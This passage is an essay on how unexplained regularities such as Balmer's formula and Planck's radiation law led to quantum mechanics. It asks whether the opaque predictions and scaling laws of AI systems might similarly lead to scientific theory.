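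A less drastic option is to weaken the demand for a known principle rather than drop it. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* considers a version on which a prediction can also qualify if it comes from enough suitable data by a method that reliably filters out errors. This still excludes a guru whose methods are a complete mystery. The paper objects that this version establishes only that AlphaFold is reliable, which everyone already accepted. It also compares knowing a program's success rate to knowing the odds in a lottery, which doesn't tell you whether a particular ticket will lose. The comparison is not quite fair to AlphaFold, because every lottery ticket has the same odds, whereas AlphaFold gives separate confidence scores for different parts of each protein, and researchers can check those scores against experiments. Where the scores have proved trustworthy, it seems reasonable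 to say that scientists know a protein's shape without knowing why it folds that way.

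## The unexplained findings that led to quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is the theory of how matter and light behave at the scale of atoms. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger worked it out in 1925 and 1926, after physicists had spent decades collecting measurements they could not explain. Some of these measurements followed a simple rule that no theory accounted for, and others contradicted an accepted theory.

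### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

Hydrogen glows when an electric current passes through it, but only at certain wavelengths, which a prism separates into coloured lines. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured four of these lines very precisely. In 1885 a Swiss schoolteacher, Johann Balmer, looked for a rule connecting them. Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, reports that each wavelength is a simple fraction multiplied by 364.56 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The fractions are 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. They look unrelated until one writes 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32. The numerators are then the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator:

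λ = B·n²/(n² − 4), with B = 364.56 nm

| n | Fraction | Calculated (nm) | Ångström's measurement (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 656.21 | 656.21 |
| 4 | 16/12 | 486.08 | 486.07 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
| 6 | 36/32 | 410.13 | 410.12 |

For n = 7, the formula gives 396.97 nm. Balmer knew of no line at that wavelength and suspected that the formula might not apply there. A colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that others had already measured the line, along with several ultraviolet lines in the light of white stars. The formula fitted those too. Engineers test neural networks in much the same way, using examples kept out of training.

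ChemTeam's *The Balmer Formula* describes the first reaction to Balmer's formula as puzzlement, because no theoretical explanation seemed possible. Without one, Balmer could only guess how to extend the formula. He proposed replacing the 4 in it with other squares, such as 9, and remarked that no known spectrum contained the resulting lines. If the constant B stays at 364.56 nm, the first line for 9 should be at 364.56 × 16/7, or about 833 nm. Friedrich Paschen did find another series of hydrogen lines in the infrared in 1908, but its first line is near 1,875 nm.

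The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg had by then found a better way to write the rule. Instead of the wavelength, he used its reciprocal:

1/λ = R(1/n<sub>1</sub>² − 1/n<sub>2</sub>²)

With n<sub>1</sub> = 2, this is Balmer's formula, and R equals 4/B, or about 10.97 million per metre. With n<sub>1</sub> = 3 and n<sub>2</sub> = 4, it correctly gives a wavelength of 1,875 nm. Balmer had wondered whether each element had its own version of B, related to its atomic weight. Rydberg found instead that the same R appears in the formulas for many elements, with small corrections to the whole numbers. R therefore looked important, but physicists knew its value only from measured spectra.

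### How Bohr derived Rydberg's constant

In 1911 Ernest Rutherford proposed that an atom consists of electrons around a tiny, heavy nucleus. According to the physics of the time, an electron circling the nucleus should give off light continuously, lose energy and spiral inward, circling faster and faster as it falls. But real atoms keep their size and emit light at fixed wavelengths.

Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, assumed that an electron can stay in certain orbits without emitting light. It emits light only when it drops from one of these orbits to another. The energy it loses equals *h*ν, where ν is the frequency of the light and *h* is Planck's constant, which came from the study of hot bodies. Bohr admitted that this rule contradicted the accepted theory of electricity and magnetism, but adopted it because the experiments seemed to require it.

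Let W be the energy needed to pull an electron out of a circular orbit in a hydrogen atom, *m* the electron's mass, *e* its charge and *f* the number of times it goes round each second. Ordinary mechanics gives

*f*² = 2W³/(π²*me*⁴)

and allows W to have any value. Bohr added the condition that W = *nhf*/2, where *n* is a whole number. Substituting *f* = 2W/(*nh*) into the equation above leaves

W = 2π²*me*⁴/(*n*²*h*²).

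An electron that drops from orbit *n* to orbit 2 loses the difference between two of these energies. Dividing the difference by *h* gives the frequency of the light:

ν = (2π²*me*⁴/*h*³)(1/2² − 1/*n*²)

This is Balmer's formula in Rydberg's form. The factor in front, divided by the speed of light, is Rydberg's constant.

Using the values of *e*, *m* and *h* available in 1913, Bohr calculated the factor as 3.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> per second. The value from hydrogen's spectrum was 3.290 × 10<sup>15</sup>. He attributed the difference of about 6% to errors in the constants. This was reasonable because physicists worked out the electron's mass from its charge, so the charge in effect entered the calculation as a fifth power, and a 1% error in the charge would shift the answer by 5%. Better measurements later removed the difference.

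The derivation also explained something that Balmer's formula could not. Astronomers had seen 33 lines of Balmer's series in the light of some stars and nebulae, but experimenters had never seen more than 12 in glass tubes. In Bohr's theory, the width of orbit number *n* is proportional to *n*². An atom with its electron in orbit 12 is as wide as the average distance between molecules in a gas at about a hundredth of atmospheric pressure. For orbit 33, the pressure would have to be several hundred times lower still. So the later lines need a very thin gas, and a huge volume of it to be bright enough to see. Knowing how the visible lines depend on the gas is the kind of what-if knowledge that Woodward requires of an explanation. *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (2013) recounts that physicists later called these very large atoms Rydberg atoms.

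### The disputed lines

The most convincing test involved lines that physicists had attributed to the wrong element. *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (McEachern and Friedrich, 2024) describes how Williamina Fleming of the Harvard College Observatory measured unfamiliar lines in a photograph of the spectrum of the star ζ Puppis in 1896. The observatory's director, Edward Pickering, first suggested that they came from an element unknown on Earth. A year later he found a single formula that gave Balmer's lines for even whole numbers and the new lines for odd ones, and concluded that they all came from hydrogen. Alfred Fowler, a British spectroscopist, produced the new lines in 1912 in a tube containing hydrogen and helium, and also attributed them to hydrogen.

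Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which makes the factor in front of the formula four times as large. For an electron dropping to orbit 4, the formula becomes

1/λ = 4R(1/4² − 1/*n*²) = R(1/2² − 1/(*n*/2)²).

The line coincides with one of Balmer's when *n* is even, because *n*/2 is then a whole number, and falls between two of them when *n* is odd. Pickering's pattern was therefore real, and Bohr's theory explained why these helium lines looked like hydrogen's. According to *Early Atomic Models* (2012), Evan Evans, a colleague in Manchester, reported in September 1913 that he had found the lines in pure helium.

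Fowler then pointed out a small discrepancy. If Bohr was right, the constant for helium should have been exactly 4 times the constant for hydrogen, but the measured ratio was about 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas in mechanics the electron and the nucleus both move around their common centre of mass. To allow for this, one replaces *m* with *m*M/(*m* + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron, and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times. The ratio should then be

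4 × (1 + 1/1,836)/(1 + 1/7,294) = 4.00163.

Fowler accepted the result. Einstein, who heard about Bohr's success with helium at a conference that year, called it "an enormous achievement".

With only an empirical formula, Fowler could have accounted for the discrepancy by giving helium a slightly different constant. But Bohr could calculate the correction from masses measured in other experiments, so he had no values left to adjust.

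However, a theory could match measurements closely and still be wrong. John Nicholson had used multiples of Planck's constant to account very accurately for unidentified lines from nebulae and from the sun's outer atmosphere. He assumed that the lines came from elements not found on Earth, but those elements do not exist. Physicists later traced such lines to familiar elements, including oxygen and iron, that had lost some of their electrons. Quantum mechanics kept Bohr's energies for hydrogen but replaced his picture of electrons in orbits, and physicists still disagree about what the new theory means.

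### Planck and the radiation of hot bodies

Planck's constant came from the study of black bodies, objects that absorb all the radiation that falls on them. A small hole in the wall of a closed oven is a good approximation. Gustav Kirchhoff argued in 1859 that the radiation from a black body depends only on its temperature, whatever the body is made of, so physicists went looking for a single universal formula. In modern notation, the one that Wilhelm Wien proposed in 1896 is

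*u* = (8π*h*ν³/*c*³)·e<sup>−*h*ν/*kT*</sup>,

where *u* is the density of radiation energy at frequency ν, *T* is the temperature, *c* is the speed of light and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. It agreed with the measurements. By 1899 Max Planck believed that he had also derived it from the theory of heat, and he said publicly that it had to be true.

In 1900 two teams in Berlin extended the measurements to wavelengths beyond 20 and later 50 micrometres, compared with less than one micrometre for visible light. According to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026), one of the experimenters, Heinrich Rubens, visited Planck at home on 7 October and showed him results that clearly contradicted Wien's law. For a body at 1,500 kelvin, the law's error at one micrometre is less than one part in ten thousand, which is easy to miss, but at 50 micrometres the law gives only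 about 17% of the true value.

Planck found a replacement within twelve days. He had been working with a quantity that describes how the entropy of a vibrating electric charge, roughly a measure of its disorder, depends on its energy U. Wien's law made this quantity proportional to U, while the new measurements made it proportional to U² at long wavelengths. Planck added the two terms together, so that U would dominate when the energy was small and U² when it was large. This led to

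*u* = (8π*h*ν³/*c*³)·1/(e<sup>*h*ν/*kT*</sup> − 1),

which differs from Wien's law only by the −1. Planck (1900), in *On an improvement of Wien's equation for the spectrum*, told a meeting on 19 October that the new formula fitted the data as well as the best three equations that others had proposed. Accuracy alone therefore gave him no reason to prefer it. He recommended it because it was simpler and gave a simple expression for entropy.

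In his Nobel lecture, *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory*, Planck (1920) called his radiation law a lucky interpolation formula, which would have "a strictly limited value" even if it were perfectly accurate. He therefore began trying to derive it as soon as he had it.

*On the theory of the Energy Distribution Law of the Normal Spectrum* (Planck, 1900), presented on 14 December, derived Planck's October formula. The derivation relied on Ludwig Boltzmann's idea that the entropy of a system depends on the number of ways its parts can share the available energy. If energy can be divided without limit, there are infinitely many ways, so they can't be counted. Planck therefore divided the energy into equal portions. Two vibrating charges can share three portions in four ways: 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3. Ten charges can share a hundred portions in about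 four trillion ways. To arrive at the October formula, Planck had to make each portion equal to *h*ν.

The derivation let Planck calculate the charge of an electron from measurements of an oven's glow, which nobody could have done with the October formula while it was only a curve through the data. From the radiation measurements, he calculated *h*, *k* and the number of molecules in a mole, the chemist's standard quantity of a substance. Chemists already knew how much electric charge a mole of ions carries, so he divided that by the number of molecules to get the electron's charge. His answer was 4.69 × 10<sup>−10</sup> electrostatic units, at a time when published estimates ranged from 1.29 to 6.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger later found 4.65 × 10<sup>−10</sup> by counting particles from radioactive material.

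### The ultraviolet catastrophe came later

*The Ultraviolet myth* (Bomark and Renstrøm, 2024) shows that Planck introduced energy quanta before physicists recognized the "ultraviolet catastrophe", the prediction from classical physics (the physics of Newton and Maxwell) that a hot body would emit infinite energy at high frequencies. Many textbooks reverse this order and say that Planck introduced quanta to solve the problem.

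The prediction depends on equipartition, the classical theorem that every independent way of moving or vibrating has the same average energy. Lord Rayleigh applied it to radiation in June 1900, but only to long wavelengths, and added an exponential factor that kept the energy finite at short ones. Physics World's *Max Planck* reports that Planck ignored the theorem because he did not consider it fundamental. Einstein first argued in 1905 that classical physics could not produce the correct law, and Paul Ehrenfest coined "ultraviolet catastrophe" in 1911.

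Planck was responding to a problem at the long-wave end of the spectrum. In *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, Montambaux (2026) notes the irony that classical physics correctly describes the long-wave measurements that led Planck to quanta.

Planck derived his formula eight weeks after announcing it, but took years to understand what the derivation implied. In a 1931 letter, he described the energy portions as "a purely formal assumption" to which he had given little thought. The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn argued that Planck had not meant to restrict the energy of the charges at all, though other historians disagree. Physics World dates Planck's acceptance that quanta lay beyond classical physics to about 1908.

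### Light, heat and magnetism

In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light released more electrons but did not make them faster. Their speed depended on the light's colour. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light consists of quanta, each with energy *h*ν, where *h* is Planck's constant and ν is the light's frequency. Suppose an electron needs 2.3 electronvolts to escape from a metal. A quantum of violet light has about 3.1 electronvolts, so the electron leaves with up to 0.8. A quantum of red light has about 1.8, which is too little to release an electron, however bright the light is. Robert Millikan's measurements later confirmed Einstein's equation.

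The conflict over specific heats was much older. The specific heat of a substance is the energy needed to warm a given amount of it by one degree. Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit found in 1819 that a mole of almost any solid they tried needed about 6 calories per degree, and equipartition later explained why. But carbon needed much less, and Heinrich Weber showed in the 1870s that it approaches the usual value when it is hot, according to *Einstein and the Quantum*.

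Equipartition also gave the wrong specific heat for gases whose molecules have two atoms. It predicted 7R/2, where R is the gas constant, not Rydberg's, but the measured value was about 5R/2, as if the molecules could move and rotate but not vibrate. Montambaux shows that this discrepancy was the second of the two "clouds" over physics that Lord Kelvin described in a lecture in April 1900, although later writers often say that he meant black-body radiation.

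Einstein explained both findings in 1907 by applying Planck's idea to vibrating atoms. An atom that can take in energy only in portions of *h*ν will hardly vibrate at all if the typical energy of heat, *kT*, is much smaller than one portion. Einstein's formula for the specific heat of a solid is

*c* = 3R·*x*²e<sup>*x*</sup>/(e<sup>*x*</sup> − 1)², with *x* = *h*ν/*kT*.

The atoms in diamond are light and tightly bound, so they vibrate fast. *On the first Solvay Congress in 1911* (2011) gives a frequency of 27.3 trillion vibrations per second. At room temperature *x* is then about 4.5, and the formula gives a little under a quarter of the Dulong–Petit value, which is close to what experimenters measure. In a letter to the 1911 congress, Rayleigh called this reasoning about gas molecules paradoxical and doubted that energy quanta were an accurate picture of reality.

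Even the early quantum theory could not explain the anomalous Zeeman effect. Pieter Zeeman found in 1896 that a magnetic field splits spectral lines, and Hendrik Lorentz used classical physics to explain why a line might split into three. But many lines split differently, such as sodium's two yellow lines, one of which splits into four and the other into six. *Wolfgang Pauli 1900 to 1930* (2010) dates the first observation of such a pattern to 1897. *One hundred years ago Alfred Landé unriddled the Anomalous Zeeman Effect* (2022) commemorates the 1921 papers in which Landé made sense of the patterns numerically. Wolfgang Pauli then found a way to interpret Landé's numbers, but it relied on half-integers that the theory did not allow. Pauli himself thought the work abominable, though Heisenberg found it beautiful. Pauli later concluded that the electron has a property with two possible values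 that classical physics could not describe. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed that the electron spins, and physicists still call the property spin.

### Kuhn on anomalies

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argues that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving problems within a framework they do not question. An anomaly is a finding that conflicts with what the framework leads them to expect. Scientists usually set anomalies aside or eventually explain them without changing the framework. For example, Newton's theory seemed to give only half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit turns, until Alexis Clairaut found in 1750 that the mistake was in the mathematics. If an important anomaly persists, scientists may lose confidence in the framework. Kuhn calls this a crisis, and it can end with scientists adopting a new framework.

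The specific heats of gases fit this definition well. The measured values differed from those predicted by the equipartition theorem, so physicists knew which theorem to doubt. Similarly, Lenard's measurements of the photoelectric effect conflicted with the wave theory of light, and the extra lines in sodium's spectrum in a magnetic field conflicted with Lorentz's theory.

Balmer's formula, by contrast, contradicted nothing when it appeared in 1885, because physicists had no theory of the atom that predicted other wavelengths for hydrogen. It was an unexplained regularity, and it gave them no indication of which assumption to give up. After 1911 it did conflict with theory, because an electron spiralling into Rutherford's nucleus should emit light of every frequency, not a few sharp lines. Similarly, carbon's specific heat was at first only an exception to an empirical rule, and it became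 an anomaly when equipartition turned the rule into a consequence of theory. A finding can therefore become an anomaly without any new measurement, if someone proposes a theory that conflicts with it.

The black-body measurements are harder to classify. They contradicted Wien's law, which Planck thought he had derived, but in 1900 nobody saw them as a threat to classical physics. Bomark and Renstrøm conclude that no crisis motivated Planck in 1900, Einstein in 1905 or Bohr in 1913, and that the idea of physics progressing through crises is hard to defend. Their evidence is strong for Planck, but Kuhn's account of crises fits the early 1920s better. Kuhn quotes a letter Pauli wrote shortly before Heisenberg's breakthrough, in which he complained that physics was terribly confused and wished he had become a film comedian.

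### What the findings had in common

All these findings were precise enough to distinguish a good theory from one that was nearly right. McEachern and Friedrich calculate that Pickering's wavelengths from 1897 would have given a ratio between helium and hydrogen of 4.00101 or 4.00011, depending on which of his sets of numbers is used. Fowler's laboratory measurements were good enough to show that the ratio was not exactly 4 and that Bohr's correction was the right size.

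Other researchers could also repeat the measurements. Balmer compared measurements from seven observers, and the values of B they implied differed by only about a tenth of a percent. Paschen, working in Hannover, wrote to Planck that he too had found deviations from Wien's law, so a fault in the Berlin apparatus was an unlikely explanation.

The findings could be stated briefly, with one constant in Balmer's formula and two in Planck's. This gave theorists a definite target. Any theory of hydrogen, for example, had to produce the difference between two squared reciprocals. Experimenters could also change the gas, the temperature, the colour of the light or the magnetic field to test a proposed explanation on cases that had played no part in suggesting it.

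The time it took to find an explanation varied enormously:

| Finding | First reported | Explanation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon's low specific heat | around 1840 | Einstein, 1907 | almost 70 years |
| Specific heats of two-atom gases | 1859 | Einstein, 1907 | 48 years |
| Balmer's formula | 1885 | Bohr, 1913 | 28 years |
| Anomalous Zeeman effect | 1897 | electron spin, 1925 | 28 years |
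| Planck's radiation formula | October 1900 | Planck, December 1900 | 8 weeks |
| Lenard's photoelectric results | 1902 | Einstein, 1905 | 3 years |

These figures depend on what counts as an explanation. If Bohr's rules do not count because they were themselves unexplained, Balmer's formula had no explanation for about 40 years, until quantum mechanics. Much of the delay also came from the need for discoveries made elsewhere. Bohr needed Rutherford's nucleus, which was discovered by firing particles at thin metal foil, and Planck's constant, which came from measurements of the radiation from heated ovens. Nobody could have found either by studying hydrogen's four visible lines more closely.

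## The argument from the history of physics

In 2024 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was spending a year at OpenAI, said that many people in his field "often compare it to physics at the beginning of the 20th century". He explained that they had many experimental results they did not completely understand, and that new experiments often surprised them (MIT Technology Review, *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*).

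Barak was talking about how networks themselves behave. A language model can learn to solve mathematical problems in English and then, after training on some French literature, solve such problems in French. He thinks statistics cannot account for this. In the same article, Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suspects that language contains a hidden mathematical pattern that the models exploit, though he calls this pure speculation. If he is right, explaining the models would also explain something about language.

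Some researchers do not think the surprises call for new theory. Under classical statistics, a model's error should fall and then rise as the model grows, but Belkin and his colleagues found that in some models the error then falls again. The Cambridge statistician Alicia Curth argued that this second fall is an illusion created by measuring a model's complexity by its number of weights. In her view, existing mathematics is enough to explain the results. Similarly, the moon's orbit seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravity until Clairaut found the mistake in the calculations.

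More recent versions of the comparison are bolder. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) likens the emerging theory of neural networks to mechanics, the branch of physics that deals with forces and motion. The online essay *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* calls on researchers to describe and share puzzling phenomena before anyone can explain them. One researcher might publish an observation, another might connect it to a different observation, and a third might work out some theory.

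Many of the people involved trained as physicists. According to the journalist 周 (2026), in *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* ("The big names in AI all studied physics"), they include several founders of the AI company Anthropic. The article describes people who once felt they had come a hundred years too late for the great discoveries in physics and have now found a golden age in AI. Their training may help them recognise a real likeness between AI and early quantum physics, but it may also make them too ready to see one.

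### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The comparison becomes an argument when someone uses it to predict where AI will lead. It then has three premises:

1. Unexplained regularities led physicists to new theories.
2. AI produces unexplained regularities.
3. AI's regularities resemble those in physics in the respects that mattered.

Few people dispute that AI produces unexplained regularities. The argument's conclusion depends mostly on how often the unexplained regularities in physics led to a theory. If some of them did, the argument supports the weak conclusion that AI's regularities can prompt questions that eventually lead to understanding. The strong conclusion, that scientists can expect to understand what AI has found, requires that such regularities usually lead to a theory, or at least that regularities like AI's do.

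Simon and colleagues come close to the strong conclusion. They list laws that scientists found as patterns in data and explained only later, including those of Kepler, Boyle, Ohm and Planck. From this history they draw only the modest inference that deep learning will probably continue to yield empirical laws. But they also argue that a network's error is so predictable that there must be a simple explanation still to be found, and they predict a theory in their title. They also offer evidence from outside history, including simplified networks whose training researchers can already describe exactly.

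### Duede on discovery and justification

The philosopher Eamon Duede offers the best support for the weak conclusion. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they test it. An idea may come from a dream or a lucky guess, and this does not count against it if it passes the tests. Balmer found his formula by playing with fractions, but that did not affect Bohr's derivation of it.

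Duede argues that an opaque network can play the same role as the lucky guess. Scientists suspect that two things are connected, collect data on both and train a network to predict one from the other. If the network does better than chance, they have a reason to look for the connection. They study how its predictions behave, propose a hypothesis and test it by other means. The network's opacity would matter if they presented its output as a finding in its own right or based a medical decision on it. But if they use the output only to decide where to look, the final justification doesn't depend on it.

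Suppose a harbour master trains a neural network on tide records, and its forecasts of high water improve when she adds weather reports. She leaves out one kind of report at a time and finds that the forecasts get worse only when she leaves out air pressure. She guesses that the sea rises when the air presses on it less. If so, a fall of 1,000 pascals, which is common before a storm, should raise the sea by the height of a column of seawater that exerts the same pressure. Seawater has a density of about 1,025 kilograms per cubic metre, so the rise should be 1,000/(1,025 × 9.8) metres, or about ten centimetres. She can check this figure against tide gauges in other ports. If the readings match, her evidence is the physics of fluids and the tide measurements, and it doesn't depend on the network.

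One might object that she made the network less opaque when she found out which reports it needed. Duede considers a similar objection, because in one of his examples mathematicians measured how strongly each input affected a network's output. He replies that the inputs were visible from the start, and that the mathematicians could have learned the same thing by trying different combinations of them, without knowing what happened between input and output.

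This is a convincing defence of using opaque models to find ideas, but it leaves out the time spent testing bad ones. If one suggestion in fifty is right and each takes a month to test, a success takes about four years on average. Scientists who knew that a network was relying on an artefact, a pattern produced by the data or the instrument, could skip some of those tests. So opacity can slow discovery even where it doesn't weaken justification. Duede also shows only that an opaque prediction can lead to a theory, and doesn't say how often to expect one.

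### Regularities that led nowhere

Simon and colleagues' list contains only laws that scientists went on to explain. Suppose physicists had noticed 200 striking regularities and 20 led to a theory. A history that mentioned just those 20 would make it seem that regularities always lead to theories, when only 10% did.

One regularity that seems to have led nowhere is the Titius–Bode rule. The German scholar Johann Titius published it in 1766, and the astronomer Johann Bode made it famous a few years later. It gives a planet's distance from the sun, in units of the Earth's distance, as

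*a* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. For Mercury, one leaves out the second term.

| Body | Distance from the rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
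| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Titius knew of only six planets. When William Herschel discovered Uranus, its distance was within about 2% of the rule's next value. The rule also had an empty place at 2.8, between Mars and Jupiter, so a group of astronomers organised a search for a missing planet. Giuseppe Piazzi, who had not yet joined them, found Ceres there in 1801. The rule had now closely matched the distances of two bodies that were not used to devise it. But when astronomers later found Neptune, the rule's distance was almost 30% too large. No accepted theory yields the rule, and many astronomers regard it as largely a coincidence.

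Balmer's formula passed the same kind of test when it fit lines that Balmer did not know about. Success on new cases is therefore not enough to show that a regularity has a theory behind it. A careful observer might still have trusted Balmer's formula more, because it matched Ångström's measurements to within about one part in 40,000, whereas the Titius–Bode rule is 5% out for Mars. Balmer also had only one constant to adjust for his four lines, while the rule has three numbers and an exception for Mercury, all chosen to fit six planets.

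But great precision is no guarantee either. In the early 1980s the Japanese physicist Yoshio Koide noticed a relation between the masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau:

(*m*<sub>e</sub> + *m*<sub>μ</sub> + *m*<sub>τ</sub>)/(√*m*<sub>e</sub> + √*m*<sub>μ</sub> + √*m*<sub>τ</sub>)² = 2/3

In the units particle physicists use, the masses are about 0.511, 105.66 and 1,776.9. The left side comes to 0.66666, within a few parts in a million of 2/3. Koide's formula implied a tau mass of about 1,777 when the measured value was about 1,784, and later measurements agreed with the formula. After more than forty years, physicists still have no accepted explanation for the formula and cannot tell whether it is a clue or a coincidence, as was true of Balmer's formula for 28 years.

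The strong conclusion needs an estimate of how often regularities like these lead to theories, and its defenders do not give one. Also, not every revolution in physics started from unexplained data. As Shalyt and colleagues point out, Einstein built general relativity, his theory of gravity, from principles such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, rather than from measurements of Mercury's orbit, and looked for evidence afterwards. Even if AI gave physicists plenty of regularities, it would supply only one of the things that have led to new theories.

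### Formulas and weights

Balmer's pattern was a single short formula, whereas a network's pattern is spread over millions of weights. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, propose a rough way to measure this difference:

*I* = 1 − N<sub>E</sub>/N<sub>O</sub>,

where N<sub>E</sub> is the number of constants that come from measurements and N<sub>O</sub> is the number of variables. Newton's law of gravitation relates four variables, the force, the two masses and the distance between them, and contains one constant. It therefore scores 3/4. Balmer's formula has two variables and one constant, so it would score 1/2. AlphaFold 2 relates two variables, a protein's sequence and its shape, by means of roughly 4,000 arrays of weights, so its score is about −2,000. That is generous, because an array counts as one constant however many weights it contains.

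The score measures how compact a relation is, but a compact relation need not explain anything. Einstein's *E* = *mc*² scores 1/2, and so does Zipf's law, an empirical formula for how often words occur in a language.

Still, compactness mattered a great deal for hydrogen, because it gave Bohr a definite formula to derive. Theorists could not try to derive AlphaFold's weights in the same way. Even a perfect theory of protein folding would not yield them, because another training run would have produced different ones. Before AlphaFold's pattern could serve as Balmer's formula did, someone would have to extract it from the network and state it briefly, and a brief statement may not exist.

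Patterns in the behaviour of networks are much more like Balmer's formula. A scaling law, for example, is short and precise. Simon and colleagues add that network researchers have an advantage over the physicists of 1885, who could not see inside an atom. Network researchers know the rule that changes the weights during training and can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues see complexity, rather than a lack of information, as the obstacle to a theory.

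The steam engine may be a better precedent for these patterns than the atom. Simon and colleagues mention it as a case of technology coming before theory. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and engineers improved on it for a century, largely by trial and error. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get out of a given amount of heat. In modern terms, he found that the fraction cannot exceed 1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub>, where T<sub>h</sub> and T<sub>c</sub> are the temperatures, measured from absolute zero, at which the engine takes in heat and gives it off. An engine that works between boiling water at 373 kelvin and a condenser at 303 kelvin can convert at most 19% of the heat into work. Carnot's limit holds for heat engines of any design, and thermodynamics, the science that grew out of his question, also covers chemical reactions and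 the radiation that Planck studied. Similarly, a theory of artificial networks might apply to learning in general. But people remember the steam engine, like Balmer's formula, because it worked.

In the discussion below the online essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, one participant compared theories of what happens inside networks to physics before the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles. The participant imagined physicists before the Second World War who wanted to know whether the sun would destroy the Earth. None of their tools could explain the sun completely, but the participant argued that it would have been a mistake to conclude that they were on the wrong track.

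The essay's author replied that those physicists already knew what the sun was made of, how it produced its energy, and how the mass, brightness and temperature of stars were related. Deep learning theorists have scaling laws, which resemble those relations between properties of stars, but only a rudimentary idea of how training produces a capable system. On this view, they are closer to Balmer's position than to Bohr's. The author has since become slightly more optimistic after reading newer work.

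*Quick paper review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, complains that their field has mostly explained existing observations. Bohr's theory did more, because it correctly assigned the disputed spectral lines to helium. The review allows one notable exception, a set of rules for carrying training settings over from small networks to large ones, but says engineers could have found these rules with much simpler methods. In the discussion that follows, the reviewer also asks why anyone should assume that the success of large models has an adequate explanation at all. Koide's formula, which still has no accepted explanation, is a reason to take that question seriously.

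### Can a black box have a crisis?

Shalyt and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to the comparison. In Kuhn's account, a new framework emerges from a crisis in the old one. They argue that a black box cannot go through such a crisis because it contains no explicit theory that could fail. When it makes mistakes, engineers just retrain it. They draw on the philosopher Mario Bunge, who wrote in 1963 that a theory which deals only with inputs and outputs lacks "conceptual handles", parts that people can question or prove wrong.

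The radiation of hot bodies illustrates the argument. When Wien's law failed at long wavelengths, Planck could tell which assumption to change. If physicists had instead trained a network on the short-wave measurements, it would probably have failed at long wavelengths too. But they could have improved it by adding the new measurements to its training data, without giving up any belief about heat or light.

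This is a good reason to doubt that retraining alone will turn a predictor into a theory, but it doesn't show that predictors can't cause a crisis. The instruments that measured long-wave radiation in Berlin contained no theory either, yet their readings led physicists to reject Wien's law. A crisis happens among scientists who hold a theory, and a network's output could make them doubt it.

Kaiser and colleagues provide the basis for such a reply. They describe an "oracular crisis", which arises when scientists find that an opaque AI system predicts better than their theories do, whereas an ordinary Kuhnian crisis arises from mismatches between theory and data. Some scientists respond to an oracular crisis by accepting the predictor as it is, and others try to make it more transparent. Kaiser and colleagues hope for AI that outputs mathematical theories instead of predictions. Scientists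 could then test a theory without looking inside the system that produced it, just as they can test a physicist's theory without examining the physicist's brain.

However, an oracular crisis is less informative than the crises of early quantum physics. The specific heats of gases cast doubt on a particular theorem, equipartition. When a network outperforms a theory, the theory may be wrong, or it may be correct but too hard to use. AlphaFold avoids calculating how thousands of atoms move under the forces between them, which would take an enormous amount of computing. Its success does not suggest that quantum mechanics is wrong about those forces. A network's success would be better evidence of a gap in the theory if scientists could calculate the theory's predictions exactly and the network still predicted better from the same information.

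Physicists also use networks to look for anomalies directly. Malone describes in *AI's black box problem* how teams at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, train algorithms on ordinary collisions and use them to pick out unusual ones. The physicists don't need to decide beforehand what a new particle would look like. They don't need to understand why an algorithm picked out a collision either, because they can examine the recorded collision themselves. This method fits Duede's account well, but it has not yet led to a discovery. In 2024 the ATLAS collaboration, which runs one of the collider's detectors, reported a search of this kind that found no significant departure from the Standard Model.

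### The history of physics in reverse

In the argument from history, theory is the natural next step after prediction. Shalyt and colleagues doubt that AI is moving in that direction, and see it as going through the history of physics backwards. In their rough outline, physicists first predicted events, then fitted equations, and later derived equations from principles, while prominent AI systems have moved from equations back to prediction alone.

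Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to incentives. Many influential researchers have concluded that methods that rely on large amounts of data and computation usually beat those that rely on human theories. If they reward prediction, they have little reason to look for the simpler underlying law. In quantum physics, by contrast, the step from regularity to theory depended on people like Planck, who wanted more than a formula that fitted the measurements.

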